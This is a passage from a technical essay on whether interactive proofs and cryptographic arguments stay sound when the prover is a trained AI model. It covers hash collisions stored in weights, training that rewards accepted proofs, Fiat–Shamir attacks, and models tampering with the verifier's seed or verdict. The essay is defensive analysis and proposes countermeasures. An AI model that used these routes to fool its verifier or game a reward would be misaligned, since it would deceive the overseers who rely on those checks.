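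Other hash functions have a clear mathematical problem underneath. One such problem is the *short integer solution* problem, or SIS. Given a table A of random numbers modulo q, the task is to find a list z of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that

Az = 0 modulo q.

This becomes a hash function if the file is written as a list x of zeros and ones and its digest is Ax modulo q. If two different files x and x′ have the same digest, then A(x − x′) = 0 modulo q, and every entry of x − x′ is −1, 0 or 1, so a collision gives a solution to the SIS problem. For example, if A is the single row (3, 5, 8) and q is 11, the files (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have the digest 8, and their difference (1, 1, −1) is a short solution. Real tables have hundreds of rows, and nobody knows an efficient way to find such solutions for them.

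Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving random instances of SIS is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of certain lattice problems. So a prover can't count on the verifier picking an easy table by chance. But those worst cases might be easy too, and Chen's 2024 paper briefly seemed to show that they were easy for quantum computers.

Designers often fill the table with repeating patterns to store it compactly and compute digests faster, and the November attack exploits this kind of structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on mainstream cryptosystems with unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recalls on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that an earlier polynomial-time quantum attack breaks a celebrated 2009 scheme for computing on encrypted data when the scheme uses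 the standard lattice structure. Bernstein (2025) also argues that one family of ordinary attacks on Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, has improved by more than 10 bits, a factor of over a thousand.

| What the prover must break | Possible use in an argument | State of attacks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured hash function, such as SHA-256 | Hash trees | Little better than generic search on the full function |
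| SIS with a random table | Hash functions and commitments | No known efficient attack, even with a quantum computer |
| Structured lattice problems | Shorter and faster commitments | Quasi-polynomial quantum attack on some of them, impractical at current sizes |
| Elliptic-curve problems | The commitment to the weights in VRMaaS | A large quantum computer would break them, but ordinary computers can't |
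| Recent problems with special structure, such as HAWK's | Mainly signatures | Large improvement on an ordinary computer within 60 hours |

Quantum attacks matter less here than they do for encryption, because a cheating prover has to open its commitment in two ways before the session ends, as Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau observed in the 1980s. An eavesdropper, by contrast, can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it in twenty years. A language model runs on ordinary chips, so unless it can use a large quantum computer during the session, the elliptic-curve commitment in VRMaaS is safe from this kind of attack. This reasoning doesn't cover a certificate that people will accept years later, since a cheater could wait for such a computer and then forge one.

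Attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers may have improved too. IT-Administrator mentions recent non-quantum attacks that run slightly faster than exponential time. It says they build on OpenAI's refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the number of variables. If the refutation stands, the strongest bound that Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson proved against short interactive proofs also loses its support. That bound assumes that even checking a certificate of unsatisfiability takes exponential time, which can't be true if a computer can settle the question faster without a certificate. Their other bounds depend on weaker conjectures, and the soundness of interactive proofs doesn't depend on any of these conjectures.

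Green mentions a bleaker possibility called Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible but simpler tools still work. Collision-resistant hash functions could exist there, and if they did, Kilian's protocol would remain sound after RSA, elliptic curves and lattice encryption had all failed. Designers of cryptocurrencies have planned to rely on hash functions alone, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake saw the November results as vindicating those plans.

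A protocol can be insecure even when the problem it relies on is hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and then reviewed the candidates himself. Eight designs failed at their stated settings or claims, and every failure was in the construction rather than in the underlying hard problem. One was a commitment scheme, based on a structured lattice problem, whose commitments could be opened to any message with certainty. A prover using it could have changed its committed record after seeing the verifier's questions, without solving any hard problem. For a laboratory worried about its own model, such mistakes are probably a more immediate danger than a collision in SHA-256.

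CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace. Hash functions are simple to combine by appending a 256-bit digest from an unrelated function to the SHA-256 digest. A collision then has to work for both functions, so the commitment stays binding as long as either one is collision-resistant. This increases a 30-level authentication path from 960 to 1,920 bytes.

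### Collisions stored in the weights

Cryptographers use the term *advice* for information that an attacker has worked out in advance. A model's weights are a very large amount of advice, prepared during training.

Suppose a protocol always uses plain SHA-256. Two colliding inputs of 64 bytes each take up 1,024 bits, a tiny part of a trillion-weight model. If the weights contained such a pair, the model could use it in every session without having to search for it, however little it could compute while answering. Its developers might not notice, since nobody knows how to read everything a model has stored. But someone, or some training process, would first have to find the pair, and generic search would take far more computation than a whole training budget allows. The risk is that the model, an earlier model or an outsider finds a faster way to produce collisions, and a colliding pair ends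 up in the weights.

The usual remedy is to pick the hash function at random. When the prover is a model, the verifier has to do this after the developers have frozen the weights. It can draw a random key and hash it together with the data, so each key gives a different function. A model that used all of its weights to store collisions, each for one key, could hold about 2^34 of them. The chance that the verifier draws one of those keys is about 2^-222 if the key has 256 bits, and still only about 2^-94 if it has 128.

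The order of the inputs matters because SHA-256 processes a file block by block and carries a short internal state from one block to the next. Putting the key first changes the state before the data arrives, so a collision prepared in advance no longer works. If the key comes last, a stored pair of equal-length files that lead to the same internal state will still collide, whatever the key is.

A fresh key also changes which computing limit matters. The model can't search for a collision under that key until it receives the key, so the 2^89 operations of training no longer count directly. The 2^61 operations of a long answer are enough to compute about 2^50 digests, and the chance of a collision among them is about 2^-157. With a fixed function and all of the training computation, the chance was 2^-101.

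But a key doesn't protect the verifier if the weights hold a general method for finding collisions, because the model can apply that method to whichever function the verifier picks. The HAWK attack is general in this way. It took 60 hours to discover, but anyone who knows it can use it on a newly generated key. The key also has to arrive after everything the model can draw on is fixed, including its files and any database it can search. The model must also have no outside help that keeps computing during the session.

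### Limiting memory instead of time

Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer showed that limiting the information a prover stores can be enough for soundness, even with no limit on its computing time. They split the prover into two parts. The first has unlimited time to compute before the protocol starts but can pass only a fixed number of bits to the second, which uses them to interact with the verifier. This fits a trained model well, because training corresponds to the first part and the frozen weights to the bits it passes on.

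The protocol lets a prover show in two messages that it has a certificate for a claim, without revealing the certificate. It uses a public function f that turns one ℓ-bit string into another. The function is linear, so a table of ℓ × ℓ bits describes it completely.

1. The verifier sends a random string x of ℓ bits.
2. The prover sends some encrypted strings and a proof that either the claim is true or it has encrypted x and f(x).

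An honest prover uses its certificate to prove the first alternative, and the encryption hides which alternative it used. The prover prepares its encrypted strings beforehand from a random string of its own. A prover with a false claim has to satisfy the second alternative by producing an encryption of f(x) for a string x it has only just seen. Unless it has stored nearly the whole table for f, it will almost always fail, and more computing time can't recover the missing information.

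Dwork, Shaltiel and colleagues, in *List-Decoding of Linear Functions and Analysis of a Two-Round Zero-Knowledge Argument*, gave a simpler proof of this in 2004. The core of it is a counting argument. There are 2^(ℓ²) linear functions of this kind. With a bits of advice, there are only 2^a possible cheating strategies. Each strategy can do well on a noticeable share of the challenges for only a limited number of functions, say t. So at most t × 2^a functions are open to attack, and a randomly chosen f is among them with probability at most

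t × 2^a / 2^(ℓ²).

As long as a is somewhat smaller than ℓ², this is tiny. The full proof is more complicated because its hypothetical attacker can also toss coins and make lucky guesses. The result holds even if the prover's developers knew f before training and chose the weights with it in mind. Soundness therefore needs no unproved assumption here, although keeping the certificate secret still does.

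The bound can cover a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. If ℓ is 2^22, about 4.2 million, the table for f has 1.76 × 10^13 bits, 10% more than the 1.6 × 10^13 bits in the weights. The verifier's challenge is then about half a megabyte.

The rest of the protocol needs much more storage and computation. The verifier has to work with a table of 2.2 terabytes, which is larger than the model itself. With 2,048-bit encryption of each bit, the prover's encrypted strings take up about 2.1 gigabytes. In the simplified version that Dwork and colleagues describe, the verifier also applies f to the encrypted bits, which takes around 9 × 10^12 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers. A single processor core doing a million of these a second would need more than three months.

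The limit on memory also fails if the model can read the table for f during the session, from a disk or over the internet. A developer relying on this guarantee has to count every file and tool the model can access as part of its advice. The protocol was designed for secrecy, so unlike Kilian's, it does not spare the verifier from reading a long certificate.

A function with a short description would avoid the huge table, but a prover could then store the description and compute f(x) when the challenge arrives, so the verifier would also have to impose a time limit. Dwork and Stockmeyer conjectured that a suitable function exists but had no candidate. The 2004 paper constructs one from a different assumption, that some problem solvable in time 2^s resists a powerful kind of circuit of size a little over 2^(s/2). Soundness then depends again on an unproved claim about what is hard to compute.

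## What repeated attempts and training against the verifier do to each guarantee

A soundness error describes a single run, but a model prover can get far more chances to cheat. A deployed model may face the verifier a billion times, users can ask it again after a rejection, and a laboratory can reward it during training whenever the verifier accepts.

### Counting false acceptances

Suppose a model makes N attempts to get false claims accepted, and the verifier draws new random challenges each time. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the verifier accepts attempt i and 0 if it doesn't. By attempt i the model may have learned a great deal from the earlier ones, but it is still a prover, and the soundness error s of an interactive proof bounds every prover. So Aᵢ is 1 with probability at most s. Expected values add up even when the events depend on one another, which gives

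E[A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N] ≤ N·s.

The probability of at least one false acceptance is also at most N·s.

The weakest multi-round proofs in MERLIN-BENCH have a soundness error just under 2^-23, or one in eight million, so a billion attempts could produce about 119 false acceptances. With an error of 2^-60, the expected number over the same billion attempts is about 10^-9. To keep the expected number over N attempts at or below δ, a designer needs an error of 2^-σ with σ = log₂(N/δ), so a thousandfold increase in attempts requires only about ten more bits.

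The work needed to gain those bits depends on the protocol. Sum-check gains them with little extra work by using larger numbers. The protocol for telling two networks apart needs one more round per bit. The spot check in Chen and colleagues' argument system needs more answers from the human judge, which makes an imperfect honest model fail more often. The table assumes a computation with 1% robustness and a model that mispredicts one in 1,000 of the judge's answers.

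| Error per run | Expected false acceptances in a billion attempts | Rounds for the two networks | Questions to the judge | Honest model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-23 | 119 | 23 | 1,587 | 20% |
| 2^-40 | 0.0009 | 40 | 2,759 | 6% |
| 2^-60 | 10^-9 | 60 | 4,139 | 1.6% |

A user's retries also count as attempts. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose verifier rejects an answer should generate another one or find a better model. If the model produces only wrong answers to the question and each run has soundness error s, the chance that the verifier accepts one within r tries is at most r·s. With s = 2^-23, ten thousand tries give a chance of at most 0.12%, but with s = 1/2, ten tries can get a false claim accepted 99.9% of the time.

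For an interactive argument, the same sum works only if the limit on the prover's computing covers all the sessions together. Suppose each of a billion sessions computes 2^50 digests of 256 bits, about as many as a very long answer allows. If every session uses the same hash function and the model can pool its results, it has 2^80 digests, and the chance of a collision is about 2^-97. If each session uses a fresh function, digests from one session don't help in another, and the chance of a collision in any session falls to about 2^-127.

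### Running copies in parallel

A designer can reduce the error by running a protocol k times and accepting only if every run passes. Running the copies one after another lowers the error exponentially for both proofs and arguments. Running them all at once saves time and always lowers the error for interactive proofs, but for arguments it can fail to lower the error at all. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed this in 1997 in *Does Parallel Repetition Lower the Error in Computationally Sound Protocols?* Until then, researchers had apparently assumed that parallel repetition worked for arguments too.

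Haitner (2009) illustrates the failure with safes, which stand for cryptographic commitments. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives the safe to the prover. The prover must return a different safe containing its own bit. Then both sides open their safes, and the verifier accepts if the bits match. A cheating prover can't see into the verifier's safe, so it succeeds half the time.

When two copies run at once, with bits b₁ and b₂, the prover can give each verifier the other's safe. It doesn't know what is in either safe, but once the verifiers open their own safes, it can open the ones it passed on. Both verifiers accept if b₁ = b₂, which happens half the time, whereas two independent guesses would succeed only a quarter of the time. If the copies run in sequence, the trick fails because the second safe doesn't exist until the first run is over.

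This is consistent with the result for interactive proofs, because a prover with unlimited computing power could break the commitments and pass every time, so the protocol never had an error of 1/2 against every prover. The N·s bound also holds, since each verifier still accepts with probability 1/2 and the expected number of acceptances is still one. The prover has only made the two runs succeed or fail together. Copies of a model that coordinate across sessions therefore can't raise the expected number of false acceptances above N·s, but they can stop a designer from lowering s by running the protocol several times in parallel.

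For any chosen number of copies, Bellare and colleagues could build a four-message protocol that fails in this way. In *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, Pietrzak and Wikström (2012) found a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies.

Parallel repetition does reduce the soundness error of many arguments, though. Bellare and colleagues proved this for every three-message argument. *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, by Håstad, Pass and colleagues, extended the result to every *public-coin* argument, in which the verifier's messages are its random coin tosses.

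The proof turns a prover that beats k verifiers at once into one that beats a single verifier. The new prover plays against the real verifier and simulates the other k − 1 itself. Before each reply, it samples possible continuations until it finds one in which all k verifiers accept, then sends the next message from that continuation. It therefore has to predict how the real verifier might continue. This is easy with public coins, because every future message is a random string. With secret coins, such as the bit in the safe, the prover may be unable to produce realistic continuations.

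Kilian's protocol uses public coins. The argument system of Chen and colleagues does too, since its verifier sends a random hash function and random positions. A designer can therefore run its 40 repetitions at the same time. But repetition doesn't help against a model that has a general way to find collisions, because the model can use that method in every copy.

For other arguments, Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* modifies the verifier so that in each round it stops and accepts with a small probability. This slightly raises the error of a single copy, but a verifier that has stopped is easy to simulate, and parallel repetition then reduces the error.

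### Training on the verifier's decisions

Amit and colleagues call their second training method *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*. The model answers a question and the trainer runs the verifier. The trainer updates the model only if the verifier accepts, which makes the model more likely to produce the same tokens again. They prove that the average update points in the direction that increases the probability of acceptance fastest. They report that later work applied the method to full-scale language models under the name *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*.

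Training against the verifier rewards the model when the verifier accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is true. The effect on a cheating model follows from the definitions of information-theoretic and computational soundness.

In an interactive proof with fresh challenges, a model with any weights gets a given false claim accepted with probability at most s. Training only changes the weights, so it can't raise that probability above s. The model will occasionally be rewarded for a false claim that was accepted because of a lucky challenge, but repeating the same messages won't help against the next challenge.

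With an argument, the cap on the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim holds only until the model finds a way to break the cryptography. For example, a model that can open its commitments to two different values can get false claims accepted every time. Because this method no longer depends on luck, training can reinforce it.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the trainer keeps the accepted exchanges and trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating, relative to honest attempts, by

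(acceptance rate when cheating) / (acceptance rate when honest).

If honest attempts pass 80% of the time and a break always works, the odds of the model using the break rather than an honest attempt grow by a factor of 1.25 per training round. A break that the model initially uses once in a million attempts becomes as common as honest attempts after 62 rounds. Against an interactive proof with a soundness error of 2^-60, cheating would almost disappear after one training round. Real training is less regular, but it shifts the odds in the same directions.

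The formula gives a second reason to keep the soundness error well below the honest acceptance rate. If the error is 1/2 and the model's honest proofs pass only 30% of the time, a model that cheats as successfully as the error allows receives more reward than an honest one. The protocol of Chen and colleagues has a proven error of at most 1/2, so a training reward based on a single run of it could have this problem.

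Finding the break is the hard part, because the verifier rejects two digests that agree in 255 of 256 bits just as it rejects two unrelated ones. The reward therefore doesn't show whether the model is getting closer, and trial and error alone is little better than brute force. A capable model could instead find an attack by reasoning, as Claude did with HAWK, or notice a flaw in how someone built the commitment scheme.

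The laboratory might not notice when this happens. After a break, s is effectively 1 and the bound c ≥ β − s no longer guarantees any accuracy, yet the acceptance rate may climb towards 100% and look like progress. The laboratory could recheck a random sample of accepted answers by a method that doesn't rely on the same cryptography. If 1% of them were wrong, rechecking 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

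The difference between the two guarantees here is a deduction, and the GCD experiment of Amit and colleagues doesn't test it. Their verifier has a soundness error of zero, so training could never reward a wrong answer. MERLIN-BENCH doesn't test it either, since it measures finished models on true claims. It would be easy to set up an experiment that trains a model against Kilian's protocol with digests cut to 32 bits, for which finding a collision takes only about 2^16 hashes, and checks whether the model learns to use one.

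Even the stronger guarantee fails if the trainer reuses challenges. Programmers often fix the random numbers to make an experiment repeatable. Suppose the verifier that checks a stored file takes its secret point from a fixed list of 1,000. A wrong file can agree with the right one at up to 999,999 points, so a model that has learned the list can choose a wrong file that agrees at all 1,000 and passes every time. The trainer has to draw new challenges in every episode, and only after the model has sent the message they test.

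When the verifier is itself a trained model, there is no proven limit on the probability that it accepts a false claim, so further training of the prover against it is a search for ways to raise that probability.

### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the interaction from a public-coin protocol. Whenever the verifier would toss coins, the prover instead hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the challenge. The prover can then produce the whole exchange alone and publish it as one message, which anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes. Micali's certificates rely on this method. According to *zkComposer* (2026), the method is standard in systems that prove a model was run, because interaction is impractical in most deployments.

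The Fiat–Shamir transform makes the challenges hard to predict, but it also lets the prover see a challenge, discard it and try again without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

In the sum-check example modulo 101, a prover that claimed 18 instead of 17 succeeded about 2% of the time. If the challenge is a hash of the prover's first message, the prover can choose among 101 messages consistent with its false total. For all but one of them, there is a challenge that would let it escape detection. If it tries them all, it has about a 63% chance of finding one whose hash gives such a challenge. If it finds none, it can try about 100 second messages for each first message, which makes success almost certain.

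A prover that can try t challenges succeeds with probability up to roughly t·s. The proof with an error of 2^-60 allowed about 10^-9 expected false acceptances in a billion interactive attempts. If the prover can compute 2^50 hashes in each session, it can succeed about once in a thousand sessions, which gives nearly a million false acceptances in a billion sessions. Reducing the expected number to 10^-9 again requires an error of about 2^-110.

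A prover with unlimited computing power can keep trying until the verifier accepts a false claim. The transform therefore turns an interactive proof into an argument, even if the original protocol used no cryptography.

The transform also reverses the advice about repetition. Suppose a designer runs 40 copies of a protocol in sequence, each with an error of 1/2. With a live verifier, a cheating prover passes all 40 with probability 2^-40. After the transform, the prover can retry each copy until it gets a challenge it can answer, then move on to the next. It needs about two tries per copy, or 80 in all. If the copies run in parallel, one hash sets all 40 challenges, and the prover needs about 2^40 tries. Protocols with many rounds are safe only if the chance of escaping detection is small in every round, as it is in sum-check over a large field.

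Implementation mistakes are common as well. Each hash has to cover the full claim and every earlier message. If the programmer leaves something out, the prover can choose that part after seeing the challenge. Liao and colleagues guard against this in VRMaaS by hashing the request's identity, the commitment to the weights, the description of every task and all earlier proof messages in a fixed order. *zkComposer* points out that the requirement slows proving, because the proof for one layer of a model can't start until the proofs for the preceding layers are finished.

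### A valid proof of a false statement

Even with a careful implementation and very small errors, designers need a reason to believe that the hash can replace random coins. The usual reason is a proof in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash as Micali's imaginary public function with perfectly random outputs. Real systems use an ordinary hash function and assume the result still holds.

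In the early 2000s, researchers built protocols that are secure with a random oracle but fail with every real hash function. Practitioners mostly ignored these examples because the researchers had designed them to fail. In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a standard protocol in *How to Prove False Statements*.

Their target combines the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum with a commitment to a hidden input. The prover claims that some hidden input w makes a circuit C produce the output y. The verifier keeps a short digest of C. In the interactive version, the verifier picks a random point r, and the two sides work back from the output to the input. The transform instead sets r to the hash of the digest, the commitment to w and the claimed output y.

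The attack uses a circuit that computes this hash itself. It works as follows.

1. The circuit reads w and treats it as the digest of some circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to w.
3. It hashes the digest, the commitment and the output (0, 0) to get a number γ.
4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by 1, so no input can produce (0, 0). The cheating prover claims that some input produces (0, 0) and sets w to the circuit's own digest. The circuit then hashes what the verifier will hash, so γ equals r.

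To compare outputs, the verifier treats each pair of numbers as a line with those values at 0 and 1, and compares the lines at r. Suppose the hash, which sets r, is 37. The real output is (37, 36), which gives the line 37 − X, and this is zero at X = 37. The claimed output (0, 0) gives a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines agree at r, the only point the verifier checks, so the prover can complete the rest of the protocol honestly and the verifier accepts every time. If the verifier had chosen r by tossing its own coins, the probability that r equaled 37 would have been one over the size of the field.

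The random-oracle proof doesn't rule this out because a perfectly random function has no short description, so no circuit can contain it. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, explain that such proofs fix the protocol first and introduce the oracle afterwards, so neither the protocol nor the circuit contains any information about it. But a real hash function is a short program, so a circuit can compute it.

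Given almost any circuit and a false output to prove, Khovratovich and colleagues can also build another circuit that computes the same function but comes with a proof of the false output that the verifier accepts. A reviewer who tested the new circuit on every input would find nothing wrong. Banning circuits that contain the hash doesn't prevent this, since a general-purpose circuit that runs programs supplied as data can receive the hash function as part of its input.

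People disagree about how much this matters. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) presents it as a glaring security issue for blockchains. A post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls it exciting as theory but predicts no practical attacks, because the circuits are still "highly contrived". That assessment seems right for a company that proves runs of one fixed, published model. Khovratovich and colleagues themselves think the attack doesn't apply to very simple circuits with a standard form. The assessment is less reassuring if a model writes the program whose output it then proves. Training that rewards accepted proofs would favour a model that deliberately wrote an attacking circuit, even though nobody would write one by accident.

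Several fixes are available, none of them fully proven for this protocol.

- **Keep the hash out of the circuit's reach.** Khovratovich and colleagues suggest a hash function that takes more sequential steps than the circuit allows, or shallower circuits with commitments to some of the intermediate values. The company Polyhedra changed its proof system along these lines after they warned it. They know of no attack on such designs, but also of no proof that they are secure. Arnon and Yogev consider the restriction impractical, because real hash functions are simple and proof systems have to handle large circuits.
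- **Add a puzzle.** In the transform proposed by Arnon and Yogev, the prover hashes its first message to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, so the circuit can't predict the challenge. Checking the solution is quick. They prove this secure for three-message protocols in an idealised model where circuits can also query the random oracle. They leave protocols with more rounds, such as the one under attack, to future work.
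- **Use specially designed hash functions.** For some protocols, theorists have proved the transform secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, without a random oracle. These results mostly cover computations with no hidden input, and the constructions are often too slow for practical use.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* avoids the issue by proving soundness only for the interactive protocol, and explicitly makes no claim about the non-interactive version.

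A laboratory that oversees its own model can do the same in practice, because both parties are online and the verifier can toss real coins. The transform is useful for a certificate that strangers will check later, such as those Ngo and Kim propose for learning algorithms, where a provider may be unwilling to rerun a heavy computation for every user.

### A verifier that the prover can't touch

Every bound in this section assumes that the verifier runs as specified and that the prover can affect it only through the protocol's messages. Amit and colleagues call the verifier the "anchor of trust" and describe it as a simple program in a trustworthy environment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into systems outside their test environments.

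Suppose a model can tamper with its verifier, by reading the random seed or overwriting the verdict, in one session out of a million. A billion false claims would produce about 1,000 false acceptances. Reducing the soundness error from 2^-40 to 2^-60 would lower that number by less than 0.001.

Training makes tampering a bigger problem because a method that works once can be reused, like a break in a hash function. Training rewards a model every time it changes the verdict or exploits a programming mistake, such as the missing degree check that raised sum-check's error from 2% to more than 99%. An interactive proof with a flawed verifier therefore behaves under training like an argument whose hash function has been broken. To keep the proof's stronger guarantee, the laboratory has to run the verifier and generate the challenges on a machine the model can't access, and send the model only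 the messages the protocol requires.
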